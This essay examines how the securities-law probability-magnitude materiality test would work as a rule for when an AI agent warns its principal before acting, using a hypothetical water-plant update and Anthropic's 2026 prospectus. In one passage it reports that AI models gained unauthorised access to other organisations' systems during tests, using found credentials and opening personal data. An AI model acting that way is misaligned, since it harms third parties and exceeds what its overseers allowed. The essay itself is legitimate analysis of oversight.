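# Why probability-times-magnitude materiality breaks down for irreversible and catastrophic AI action risks

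## The probability-magnitude test and its use for AI agents

In United States securities law, a fact is *material* when it matters enough that omitting or misstating it can mislead investors. Materiality is harder to judge for an event that may never happen than for one that already has, such as the loss of a company's largest factory. For uncertain events, courts use the *probability-magnitude test*, under which materiality depends on how likely the event is and how large its effect on the company would be. The Supreme Court adopted the test in 1988, in a case about merger talks.

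The test could also be applied to AI agents. An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions such as running code, sending messages or changing settings on other machines. Its *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Any of these actions can go wrong, so the agent's designers have to decide which possible failures it should report to its principal before proceeding. One obvious rule, supported by decades of case law, is to report whatever is likely enough and big enough to matter. This rule handles everyday business risks well but does much worse when the possible harm is catastrophic or permanent, for reasons that go back to the problem the judges were trying to solve.

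### Basic v. Levinson

Basic Incorporated made chemical refractories, heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. Combustion Engineering, which made a different kind of refractory, had considered buying Basic since the mid-1960s but feared antitrust trouble. Regulatory action in 1976 eased that fear. Representatives of the two companies began discussing a merger in meetings and phone calls that September, and a Combustion planning document from October listed buying Basic for $30 million as an objective.

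Basic then publicly denied the talks three times, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). On October 21, 1977, after heavy trading and a new high in the stock, a Cleveland newspaper reported Basic's president as saying that the company knew of no reason for the activity and was not negotiating with anyone. On September 25, 1978, the company told the New York Stock Exchange that management knew of no development that would explain the trading. On November 6, it told shareholders much the same in a nine-month report. Six weeks later, Basic asked the Exchange to suspend trading, and on December 19 its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share.

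Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. According to Justice White's partial dissent, the stock was at $20 when the period began and the last of them sold at just over $30, so virtually all of them had made money, though they had missed the $46. They relied on Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. The rule forbids untrue statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make the speaker's other statements misleading.

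So the main question in the case was whether early merger talks, which often come to nothing, are material. The trial court said no, because Basic's talks were not "destined, with reasonable certainty, to become a merger agreement in principle." The appeals court held that even trivial talks become material once a company denies having them. All six Supreme Court justices who took part rejected both positions.

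Basic wanted a bright-line rule that merger talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure. Supporters of the rule argued that news of fragile talks might give investors false hope, that early publicity might wreck a deal, and that companies need a rule they can follow. Justice Blackmun, writing for the Court, answered the first argument by quoting another judge's remark that it "assumes that investors are nitwits." He thought the second concerned when a company must disclose the talks, not whether the news matters to investors. He rejected the third because a rule's being easy to follow does not justify it if it defeats what Congress wanted the securities laws to achieve. Designers of AI agents similarly want a rule that software can apply.

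The Court assembled a new standard from older decisions and sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Basic's talks were material.

### Where the standard comes from

The test builds on a U.S. Supreme Court decision about shareholder voting, *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries and then proposed to acquire all of its assets. A TSC shareholder complained that the document used to seek shareholders' votes left out facts about National's control of TSC and about how favourable the deal was. The appeals court had treated as material anything a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important. The Supreme Court instead required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The complaining shareholder does not have to prove that the fact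 would have changed the vote, only that it would have carried real weight in a reasonable shareholder's thinking. In the Court's alternative wording, disclosure must have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available." The total mix is all the information the investor already has, so a fact that merely repeats what investors know adds nothing to it.

The "substantial likelihood" in *TSC* concerns the investor's reaction, and the event itself can be far less likely. For example, a reasonable investor may be nearly certain to care about a 10% chance of bankruptcy. In *Materiality In Review*, a practitioner's note published by the law firm Bracewell, Terrell (2021) argues from the Court's wording that "substantial likelihood" means more than 50%, but concedes that the Court never put a number on it.

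The *TSC* test is fairly easy to apply when the fact is settled. For uncertain events, the Supreme Court borrowed a formula from *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. In November 1963, Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled its first exploratory hole near Timmins, Ontario. The core averaged 1.18% copper and 8.26% zinc over 602 feet, and five experts for the company's side had never seen or heard of a comparable first hole in a base-metal deposit. But one hole could not prove that there was a viable mine. The company concealed the hole, drilled a barren core nearby and began acquiring the surrounding land. Meanwhile, insiders and people said to have received their tips increased their holdings from 1,135 shares to 8,235, plus options to buy 12,300 more.

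The trial judge thought the drilling results became material only the following April, after more holes had confirmed the find. The Second Circuit disagreed and found that insiders had broken the law by buying stock as early as November. One remarkable hole was enough to make the results material, even though a commercial mine was still far from certain. The stock, at about $17 when drilling began, passed $58 by the middle of May. In the passage that *Basic* adopts, the appeals judges wrote that materiality depends on "a balancing of both the indicated probability that the event will occur" and its expected size "in light of the totality of the company activity."

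Finally, the test draws on a remark by Judge Henry Friendly in *SEC v. Geon Industries* (1976). He wrote that for a small corporation, being absorbed in a merger is the most important event of its life, "to wit, its death." News of such a merger can therefore become material earlier than news of a lesser deal, even though most mergers at that stage probably fail. Blackmun endorsed this reasoning and explained what evidence to consider. Board resolutions, instructions to investment banks and negotiations bear on probability, while the sizes of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price bear on magnitude. No single factor short of closing the deal is necessary or sufficient to make merger talks material.

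### Multiplying and weighing

Lawyers describe this test in two ways, and the difference matters a good deal for AI agents.

On the *product reading*, an event is material if its probability *p* multiplied by the magnitude *M* of the loss or gain it would cause is greater than a threshold *T*, or *p* × *M* > *T*. Careful writers put it this way. Terrell says that under *Basic* materiality is "effectively the product of both such variables," and NYU Law's case summary, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, describes the Court as assessing uncertain events by their probability "multiplied by the magnitude."

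On the *balancing reading*, the test is a judgement on all the facts. Higher probability can make up for lower magnitude, and vice versa, but there is no formula or fixed threshold.

The text of *Basic* favours the second reading. The borrowed formula uses the word "balancing." Blackmun also cited an advisory committee's warning to the SEC against confining materiality to a rigid formula, and he told courts to heed it. In a footnote, he quoted the committee's view that materiality is a matter of judgement and that "it is not possible to translate this into a numerical formula." Friendly's remark about corporate death fits either reading, since a larger *M* lowers the *p* needed to reach any given *T*.

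A rough calculation with the figures from *Basic* shows how the readings differ. Suppose the threshold were 1% of the share price, though no court set such a figure. With the stock at $30 and a possible offer of $46, the gain is $16 and the threshold is 30 cents, so any chance of a merger above about 2% would be material. Nearly all serious merger talks between two chief executives would meet that test. Yet Blackmun listed for comparison one decision that treated mere "overtures" as immaterial, and another that reached the same result for a one-sided offer to negotiate that the target never acknowledged. A judge who weighs the facts can reach those results even if the chance of a merger was above 2%.

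Some objections to the test therefore apply only to the product reading. If multiplication gives absurd answers when *p* is tiny and *M* is enormous, a defender can fairly reply that the Supreme Court never told anyone to multiply. Other objections apply to both readings, because both measure magnitude by what the event means for the company and both need some idea of the probability. Weighing the facts of a case provides no more information about an unprecedented failure than multiplying two numbers does.

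The product reading still deserves attention because it is the version people are likely to build. A firm that runs thousands of agent actions a day wants a rule it can write down, test and audit, and "multiply and compare" is such a rule. An agent built on a language model could in principle weigh probability and magnitude by judgement instead, but its principal would then have to trust a judgement that is much harder to check than a calculation.

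Whether the test applies beyond mergers is disputed. The Court said in a footnote that it was not addressing other uncertain information, such as earnings forecasts. Terrell thinks the test covers all contingent events, noting that the formula came from a case about drilling. The SEC declined in 1989 and again in 2020 to use the *Basic* test for the part of a company's periodic reports in which management discusses known trends and uncertainties. Its 2020 explanation, which Terrell reproduces, was that the test might make companies disclose large but improbable events, and that it was developed for mergers, where people can readily estimate the probability. The SEC instead asks whether a known event is "reasonably likely," which excludes remote events however large they are. In objecting to the disclosure of large but improbable events, the SEC treated as a defect the one feature of the test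 that might bring a rare disaster to someone's attention.

### Why there has to be a line

*TSC* gives the standard reason not to avoid all this by disclosing everything. If the bar for materiality is too low, managers who fear liability will "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information," and shareholders will make worse decisions. *TSC* raised the bar by changing "might" to "would."

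The worry applies to AI agents with little change, and may be more serious for them. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in an afternoon and attaches a warning to each because each could conceivably fail. Its principal will soon be approving actions without reading the warnings, including the one that mattered. This can leave the principal about as uninformed as if the agent had reported nothing, even though the record makes the agent look responsible.

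Courts have a related doctrine for facts that a company discloses but buries among other information. Terrell cites *Kohn v. American Metal Climax* (1971), in which a district court held that the more material a fact is, the more prominently the company must present it. An agent's designers would need a similar rule as well as a threshold, because the principal learns nothing from a line in a log file that nobody opens.

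### When anyone has to speak

Under American law, whether a fact is important enough to be material is a separate question from whether anyone has to reveal it. "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading," Blackmun wrote in another footnote to *Basic*. The company got into trouble because it spoke when it could have said "no comment."

The U.S. Supreme Court made this point more precise in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary ran storage terminals for bulk liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which is typically close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% cap on sulphur in shipping fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because of the decline in the No. 6 market, and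 its stock fell by about 41%. An investor argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the cap as a known uncertainty, so its silence was fraud.

A unanimous Court held that silence of this kind cannot support a private suit under Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits half-truths but not pure omissions. Justice Sotomayor explained that a speaker makes a *pure omission* by saying nothing, and tells a *half-truth* by saying something accurate while withholding information that would change its meaning. In her example, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission if he tells his parents nothing, and tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert. Other provisions do punish pure omissions, including Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statements companies file when they offer securities. The SEC can also still enforce its own disclosure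 rules.

If an AI agent reports that an update "passed all tests and is ready to go" but leaves out a known way for it to fail, the report is a half-truth, and the materiality standard applies to it naturally. An agent that installs the update without saying anything has made no statement to correct. Requiring a warning in that case takes a separate duty to speak before acting, imposed by the agent's instructions, the developer's policy or a contract. The probability-magnitude test cannot create that duty, but it can determine when the duty applies.

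### Moving the test to an AI agent

With such a duty in place, the parts of the test transfer roughly as follows.

| In securities law | For an AI agent about to act |
|---|---|
| The issuer (the company whose shares people trade), as the party that knows and speaks | The agent |
| The issuer, as the yardstick for magnitude | The principal's firm |
| The reasonable investor | A reasonable principal in the same position |
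| The choice to buy, sell or vote | The choice to approve, change or stop the action |
| The uncertain event | An outcome the action might cause |
| The total mix | What the principal already knows from the task, earlier messages and available records |

The issuer has to appear twice because it has two roles in the original test. Its managers hold the information, and its size determines what counts as large. With an AI agent, these roles are separate because software holds the information while a firm or a person bears the loss.

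Disclosure by an agent also differs from corporate disclosure because it can prevent the event it warns about. An ordinary shareholder who learns of merger talks can hold on to the shares but usually has little power over whether the merger happens. A principal who learns that an action might cause a failure can forbid the action. This makes a timely warning from an agent worth more than most corporate announcements, and a late one worth much less.

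The test applies to AI agents only by analogy, because Rule 10b-5 governs deception in connection with buying or selling securities, and an agent asking its employer for permission to install software isn't buying or selling any. The current legal discussion of AI and materiality is mostly about what companies should tell investors rather than what an agent owes its principal. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that firms report AI's material effects on their operations, customers and results. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, applies the *TSC* standard to the same kind of corporate statement and warns against "disclosure checklists," according to JD Supra's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI*.

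Existing securities law may not extend easily to AI agents. Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, argued in the June instalment of the firm's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that liability and disclosure both rest on "the ability to attribute conduct to human actors" and to assess their intent. In the July instalment he asked whether the disclosure regime can cope with systems whose behaviour their deployers cannot fully predict. A designer who borrows the probability-magnitude test therefore gets its logic without the courts, juries and penalties that enforce it.

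### The water plants

Suppose a software firm worth $200 million sells control systems to water utilities. One of its engineers asks an AI agent to push a control update to 400 water plants. From the information it has, the agent estimates a 5% chance that the update will need $40,000 of rework and a 0.1% chance of a failure that would cost the public $5 billion. The firm's rule, based on the product reading, requires the agent to disclose any expected loss above $2 million, or 1% of the firm's value, before acting.

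The expected cost of the rework is five per cent of $40,000, or $2,000, which is a thousandth of the threshold. The agent can go ahead without mentioning it, and most engineers would be annoyed if it did.

Now suppose the agent also notices that the update removes a feature one large customer depends on, and that there is a 10% chance the customer will cancel a $30 million contract. If the whole $30 million counts as the loss, the expected loss is $3 million. Under the rule, the agent should speak, and any sensible manager would want it to. If the manager had already written that the customer might leave over this feature, the warning would add nothing to the total mix and the agent could skip it.

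The product reading and the balancing reading give the same answer for both risks, and they usually will for ordinary commercial matters. They differ when the expected loss is near the threshold. At a 6% chance of cancellation, the expected loss is $1.8 million and the rule permits silence, but someone weighing the facts would probably still mention a possible loss equal to 15% of the firm. A cautious designer can fix that by lowering the threshold a little, which would cause a few more interruptions.

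The easy cases depend on two conditions that the 0.1% chance of a $5 billion failure lacks. First, the firm that makes the decision also bears the loss, so it makes sense to measure the loss against the firm's own value. A corporate prospectus has the same limits, and even Anthropic's is written for people who may buy the shares. Second, the firm can estimate the probabilities from experience. It has shipped updates before and knows roughly how often they need rework, but nobody may have a comparable record for a rare structural failure such as the collapse of the mining company Vale's dam in Brazil.

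Money can also repair the damage. Engineers redo the work, or the sales team finds another customer. Because the firm survives each loss, it can budget for the average. A thousand updates with an expected rework cost of $2,000 each will cost about $2 million over time. The probabilities are large enough that a small error in them changes the expected cost little. When someone later asks whether the agent should have spoken up, the stakes are low enough that they can judge its estimate by what it knew at the time.

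## Magnitude measured against one firm

The software firm loses $30 million if its customer cancels. If the update makes 400 water plants fail, the public loses $5 billion, of which a firm worth $200 million can pay only a small part. The probability-magnitude test leaves out the rest because it measures an event's magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity." The Second Circuit wrote that phrase about a mining company's drilling results, and the Supreme Court repeated it in *Basic*.

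The phrase makes magnitude a ratio, because a court must compare the event with everything else the company does. That is why Blackmun treated the sizes of the two merging companies as evidence. This is the right comparison for investors, since someone with $1,000 in a company's shares wants to know how much of that money is at risk. A $10 million fine would take half the value of a $20 million company but only one ten-thousandth of the value of a $100 billion company.

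The ratio is not useful to people outside the company, because the same harm counts for less when a larger firm causes it, and any harm beyond what the shareholders can lose doesn't count at all.

### The same harm in a larger firm

Suppose an agent's action has a 2% chance of polluting a river, and the firm would have to pay $25 million for the clean-up. The expected loss is $500,000. If the agent must disclose any expected loss above 1% of the firm's value, whether it has to disclose this one depends on the firm's size, even though the damage to the river would be the same. At a $40 million firm, the threshold is $400,000, so the agent must disclose the risk. At a $200 million firm, the threshold is $2 million, so it doesn't have to. At a $100 billion firm, the threshold is $1 billion, so the agent wouldn't have to disclose the spill even if it were certain.

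There are decent arguments for letting the threshold rise with the firm's size, but they are weaker when an AI agent gives the warning. The managers of a huge company can't attend to every half-million-dollar risk, but the agent can warn whoever runs the project, and that person's capacity to read warnings has little to do with the company's size. A huge company can also pay for the clean-up, which would matter to the people downstream, but the ability to pay matters less here than in securities law because an agent's warning comes early enough to prevent the spill.

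A designer could address this by setting each team's threshold in dollars. Magnitude would then no longer be measured against the "totality of the company activity", but the other problem would remain.

### Where the loss stops counting

Shareholders have limited liability, so if a company owes more than it has, their shares become worthless but they do not have to pay the remaining debt. A $200 million disaster and a $5 billion disaster would both wipe out the shareholders of a $200 million firm, so the two are equally large when measured by shareholders' losses.

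This has an odd effect on the product reading. Let *V* be the firm's value, *M* the full harm and *t* the threshold as a fraction of *V*. Since the shareholders can lose no more than *V*, the rule becomes

*p* × min(*M*, *V*) > *t* × *V*.

For any harm at least as large as the firm, min(*M*, *V*) equals *V*, which cancels and leaves *p* > *t*, a test that doesn't depend on magnitude. With a 1% threshold, the agent reports a firm-destroying event only if its probability is above 1%, whether the event would cost $200 million or end civilisation. So where magnitude is largest, it can no longer make up for a small probability, as the rule was supposed to allow.

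The cap is the most the firm can pay, and the firm will often pay less. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to the update, or a contract may limit what the utilities can recover.

The balancing reading reduces this problem but does not solve it. A judge who weighs the facts has no fixed 1% threshold and might think that even a small chance of ruin matters to investors. Friendly's remark about merger as corporate death supports that view. But the company's death is also the top of his scale, so any later harm to the public cannot raise an event's magnitude further. A judge might also notice that young software firms fail for ordinary reasons at a rate far above 0.1% a year, so an extra 0.1% chance of ruin would add little to what investors already know.

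### The water plants, counted twice

The most the firm can lose from the control update is the whole $200 million. A 0.1% chance of that is an expected loss of $200,000, a tenth of the $2 million threshold, so the agent pushes the update without disclosing the risk. But the failure could cause $5 billion in losses to the public, and a 0.1% chance of that is an expected loss of $5 million. That is two and a half times the threshold, so the agent has to disclose the risk if magnitude is measured for the public.

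Counting the public's losses is not enough if the threshold still depends on the firm's value. The table compares the same update at firms of different sizes, assuming each would pay for the damage until its money ran out.

| Firm's value | Threshold (1%) | Expected loss to the firm | Must the agent disclose it? | Expected loss to the public | Must the agent disclose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
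| $20 million | $200,000 | $20,000 | No | $5 million | Yes |
| $200 million | $2 million | $200,000 | No | $5 million | Yes |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $1 million | No | $5 million | No |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $5 million | No | $5 million | No |

If the agent counts only a firm's own loss, it warns none of the firms in the table about the failure. If it counts everyone's loss, it warns the two small firms but not the two large ones. The cutoff is a firm value of $500 million, where 1% of the firm's value equals the public's expected loss. The $100 billion firm gets no warning in either case, even though it could pay the full $5 billion and so has a strong financial reason to want one.

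### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, discussed catastrophic harm in the prospectus it publicly filed with the SEC on October 26, 2026. A prospectus describes a company's business and finances for potential buyers of its shares, including the "risk factors" that could make the shares a bad investment.

Anthropic's risk factors are unusually long. They fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

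In the sentence that drew most attention, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it in full, along with a warning that more autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." Anthropic wrote that such actions could result from misalignment with what people intend, mistakes in specifying the system's objective, or self-preserving behaviour. It also conceded that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have bypassed them before.

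Some of the harm to outsiders had already happened. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. This is somewhat reassuring about the models' motives, but it also means an agent can harm third parties while doing roughly what its principal asked. The cost to Anthropic of one such break-in would be hard to find in its accounts.

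Anthropic's warning about insurance comes close to describing the cap on losses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity to cover the harm. The company might then have to pay out of its own assets. Investors could see their shares go to zero, while people hurt in the incident may have nobody left to pay them once those assets are gone. Anthropic has promised by contract to cover some losses suffered by others, and the prospectus discloses that some of these promises, called indemnities, are uncapped, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Even an uncapped indemnity can't pay out more than the company has, and it protects only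 the people it names.

The risk-factor pages present harms throughout as events that could hurt Anthropic's "reputation and brand, business, financial condition, and results of operations," in the wording that ABC News quotes. Ortutay reports Anthropic's warning that a serious safety incident caused by another developer's model could lead to reputational damage to the whole industry, a public backlash and sweeping regulation that "could adversely affect our business." In that passage, the people hurt by a rival's AI matter because their injuries might lead to rules that cost Anthropic money. This framing reflects the form Anthropic was filling in more than callousness on the company's part. The form does leave room to mention other victims, and according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic did say that a severe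 incident could affect customers and the public, while listing the liability, regulatory costs and lost trust that would follow.

The prospectus may warn of human extinction because the estimated probability is high, which would make the warning weak evidence that the probability-magnitude test reaches far enough. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Any rule with a 1% threshold would catch a 10% chance of losing the whole company, whether or not the rule caps magnitude at the company's value. With the cap, a 0.1% chance of disaster would fall below the threshold, and a warning about extinction at 10% doesn't show how investors would learn of that risk. Companies also have a separate reason to list every risk they can think of, because it is harder to sue them over a risk they have disclosed.

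### Two complaints about the prospectus

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic undersold the danger even to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treats problems with aligning its models as mostly ordinary ones. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. The quoted sentence is indeed passive, and "Concerns have been raised" leaves it unclear whether Anthropic shares them, although its chief executive has given a double-digit probability. Mowshowitz also calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate that nobody will read, which is the avalanche of information that the *TSC* court worried about. If he is right, investors learned less from the 69,800 words than they would have from a page of plain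 statements.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, grants that Anthropic warned investors with "unusual zeal". But he objects that the filing covers harms only insofar as they might become a cost to Anthropic. He wants the company to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about how its products could harm everyone else.

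Chakravorti finds support for it in Delaware law. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a wider public benefit. The company must also report periodically on how it has served the people "materially affected by the corporation's conduct." Here "materially" refers to the company's effects on others. Chakravorti says that Anthropic's reports so far describe effort rather than results.

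Chakravorti bases the contents of the new statement on a register of 103 AI risks that he built with Oxfam, which records who bore each harm. His examples include people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, and a doctor in Poland whose skills declined through reliance on software. He wants Anthropic to say who checks its AI's work, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He says Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once in the prospectus and never mentions the loss of human skills.

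The proposal corrects whose harm is counted, but it would do less for rare catastrophes. Chakravorti compiled his register from investigations, court proceedings, media and technical reports, so it covers past harms better than unprecedented ones, such as a failure of 400 water plants. He also argues that harm to third parties will eventually matter to future investors. That argument may help persuade companies, but it again makes shareholders' interests the reason to care. A periodic statement would also come too late for most of an agent's actions. The closest equivalent for an agent would be a second line in its report before each risky action, stating the possible harm to people outside the firm.

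### What investors have that third parties lack

The same event can harm both investors and third parties, but disclosure helps investors much more because they can choose whether to take the risk. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, before trading began on November 19, 2026. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that the shares ended their first day at $97.17. Every buyer had access to the prospectus's warning and could have declined to buy, which is how disclosure should work by the standards of securities law.

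A lower share price also compensates investors for the risk. If buyers think there is a 10% chance that a share will become worthless, they will offer less for it and get a better return if the disaster never comes. The town that drinks the water may well benefit from the software, but nobody has offered to compensate it for the extra 0.1% risk.

Direct Message News writes, "Investors can buy the upside. Nobody can buy out of the downside." An investor who changes their mind can sell the same afternoon, but moving a family away from a water supply takes months, and people can only do it if they know there is a reason to.

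Section 11 also lets investors recover their losses when a company leaves a required material fact out of its registration statement. Third parties generally have to wait until they are hurt and then sue over the injury. If the plants fail and the software firm hands over all it has, victims with $5 billion in losses will share $200 million, or four cents on the dollar, before legal fees. Money also does little for victims who die.

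The two groups overlap, because someone who lives near one of the plants may own shares in the firm. But the test counts only that person's interest as a shareholder, which is usually far smaller than their interest as a neighbour.

### When the principal gains from going ahead

Suppose the agent does tell its principal about the 0.1% chance. In the river example, a warning gave someone an opportunity to prevent the harm. Whether the person warned uses that opportunity depends on what they stand to gain and lose.

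Suppose the update will earn the software firm $1 million. The firm's own expected loss from a failure is $200,000, so proceeding leaves it $800,000 ahead on average. The public's expected loss is $5 million, so for everyone together, the update costs about $4 million more than it brings in. A principal who cares only about the firm's money will approve the update even after reading and understanding the warning. The same is true of any update that earns the firm between $200,000 and $5 million, so better disclosure to the principal does not protect the public in that range.

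Few managers think quite like this. Many would stop the update if they learned that it might disable 400 water plants, out of decency or because they depend on the water themselves. A written warning also makes it harder to claim later that nobody knew, which raises the legal risk of ignoring it. The firm's assets still cap any damages it pays, but limited liability does not keep a manager out of prison. A warning to the principal is therefore worth having, but a designer can't count on it to protect third parties when the firm stands to gain financially from ignoring it.

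Anthropic told investors that it might delay, restrict or decide against releasing a model if more safety testing was needed, and that these choices could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, as EconoTimes reports. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) adds that the company called the returns on its safety spending unclear. When the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Direct Message News. Mowshowitz reads the filing as less firm than that, and expects the company to let outside evaluators work inside it but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Whether Amodei or Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's managers already know about the danger, and telling them again would not determine what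 they do.

An AI agent therefore has to decide whom to tell as well as what to disclose. It could tell the utilities that run the plants, since they bear more of the harm and can refuse the update. But principals would soon stop using an agent that shared their affairs with outsiders whenever it was worried. A designer might instead bar the agent from pushing the update until the utilities have agreed to it, which leaves the firm to inform them.

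### Diversified shareholders

One reply is that investor materiality already covers harm to society, because a pension fund or index fund may hold shares in thousands of companies. If one of them causes a disaster that damages the others, the fund loses money on those holdings too. Madison Condon similarly argued in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) that large diversified investors have a financial reason to make fossil fuel companies cut emissions, even at a cost to those companies, because climate change hurts the rest of their holdings. On this view, the reasonable investor in *TSC* is a fund with a stake in the whole economy and would want to know about the water plants.

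A diversified investor does bear some of the harm that a firm causes to other companies. Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company, including the software firm. If the firm fails, the fund loses 5% of $200 million, or $10 million. If $1 billion of the $5 billion in harm falls on other listed companies, such as insurers and factories that need clean water, the fund loses another $50 million. Its total loss is $60 million, six times its loss on the software firm alone.

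But the other $4 billion falls on households, towns and unlisted businesses, and affects the fund little, if at all. Stock ownership is also very uneven, so shareholders' losses are a poor measure of the public's losses. A harm that fell mainly on people with no savings could be terrible and barely move the market.

Because the fund is diversified, it counts more of the harm than a single-company investor does, but it also compares that harm with a far larger total. If the whole market is worth $60 trillion, the fund has $3 trillion invested, and 1% of that is $30 billion. A $60 million loss would be far too small to be material to the fund, even if the failure were certain.

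The reply is stronger for the very largest disasters. A catastrophe that halved the world economy would be material to any diversified fund, and the fund couldn't avoid it by holding other shares. Here the reasonable investor and the reasonable citizen want much the same information. But the *Basic* test measures an event against the totality of the *company's* activity, not the investor's portfolio. The managers of one firm usually have little idea what else their shareholders own. The founders of a small private firm may own little besides their shares in it.

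Senator Elizabeth Warren's response to Anthropic's filing shows how concern for the public can turn into concern for savers. According to Direct Message News, she told Amodei in a letter that the risks needed a closer look before the public markets became tied to them, and she separately warned of threats to Americans' retirements. Those worries are real, since many people who never chose to buy Anthropic shares may end up with some through a retirement fund, but losses to retirement savings are a poor starting point for measuring an existential risk.

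### Double materiality

The European Union has tried a more direct remedy in its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022, which requires large companies to report according to *double materiality*. They must assess both how social and environmental matters affect their finances and how their activities affect people and the environment, and report any matter that is material in either respect. A company whose factory poisons a river must therefore report the damage even if it never expects to pay for it.

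The outward test measures the severity of a harm without reference to the company's value. Under the detailed disclosure standards that the European Commission adopted in 2023, companies judge severity by how grave the harm is, how widely it spreads and how hard it is to put right. For harms that might happen, they also consider likelihood. When the possible harm is to human rights, severity takes precedence over likelihood, so a company can't dismiss a grave abuse just because it is unlikely.

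The law now covers far fewer companies than originally planned. In 2025 the EU postponed reporting by two years for most companies that had not yet begun, and early in 2026 it adopted amendments that limit the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. The law still requires double materiality. The main reason given for the cuts was the reporting burden, which is a fair complaint because assessing a company's effects on others means gathering information about people with whom it may have no dealings.

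A software firm worth $200 million is very unlikely to have the €450 million in turnover that the new limits require, so it would have no duty to report under the directive, however many water plants depended on its code. The standards measure harm by its effect on people, but the law uses company size to decide who must apply them. A size limit suits harms that grow with a company's payroll, such as poor working conditions, but software harms don't grow that way, because a firm with 50 employees can push an update to 400 plants.

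Double materiality answers the philosophical objection by showing that the law can require companies to report harm to outsiders without first converting it into harm to shareholders. It answers the practical objection less well. Companies report annually on their activities as a whole, while an AI agent has to assess a single action before taking it. Companies also apply the standards largely by judgement, much like the judges in *Basic*, so a designer cannot simply turn the standards into a rule for software.

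### Measuring magnitude for society

Suppose the designer still multiplies probability by magnitude, but has the agent count harm to everyone and compare the result with a fixed sum, such as $2 million, regardless of the firm's value. A fraction of society's wealth would not work as the threshold, because the risk to the water plants would fall below 1% of a national economy just as it falls below 1% of a giant firm's value. Some recent AI laws also use fixed thresholds, set in deaths or dollars.

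With this change, every firm in the table gets the warning. A company can't lower its duty to disclose by growing, or by putting a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets. The expected cost of rework is still $2,000, so the agent doesn't report it.

The agent's job becomes harder, though, because it knows much about its principal's contracts and very little about who drinks from which reservoir. It also has to put deaths and dollars on the same scale. US federal agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make a $5 billion failure equivalent to fewer than 500 deaths. People can reasonably object to that conversion, but a rule that compares a single number with a threshold needs one. And once *M* has no cap, a few extreme outcomes can dominate the total.

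The firm already has duties to people outside it, such as the duty not to injure them through negligence, and an employee who noticed a danger to them would be expected to mention it. This is the answer if the principal, too, objects that it hired the agent to look after its own interests and is now paying for warnings about other people's.

Counting the public's losses also makes the agent's decision more sensitive to small differences in the estimated chance of failure. With a $2 million threshold and the firm's loss capped at $200 million, the agent would stay silent whether that chance were 0.1% or 0.9%. With $5 billion at stake, the expected loss reaches the threshold at 0.04%. An agent that estimated the chance at 0.03% would push the update without comment, while one that estimated it at 0.05% would have to stop and report the risk.

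## Probabilities that nobody can estimate

Whether the agent warns anyone about the water plants can now depend on whether the probability of failure is 0.03% or 0.05%. Nobody can measure a difference that small for a failure that has never happened. The software firm has no record of such a failure, so the 0.1% has to come from an argument, an analogy or a guess.

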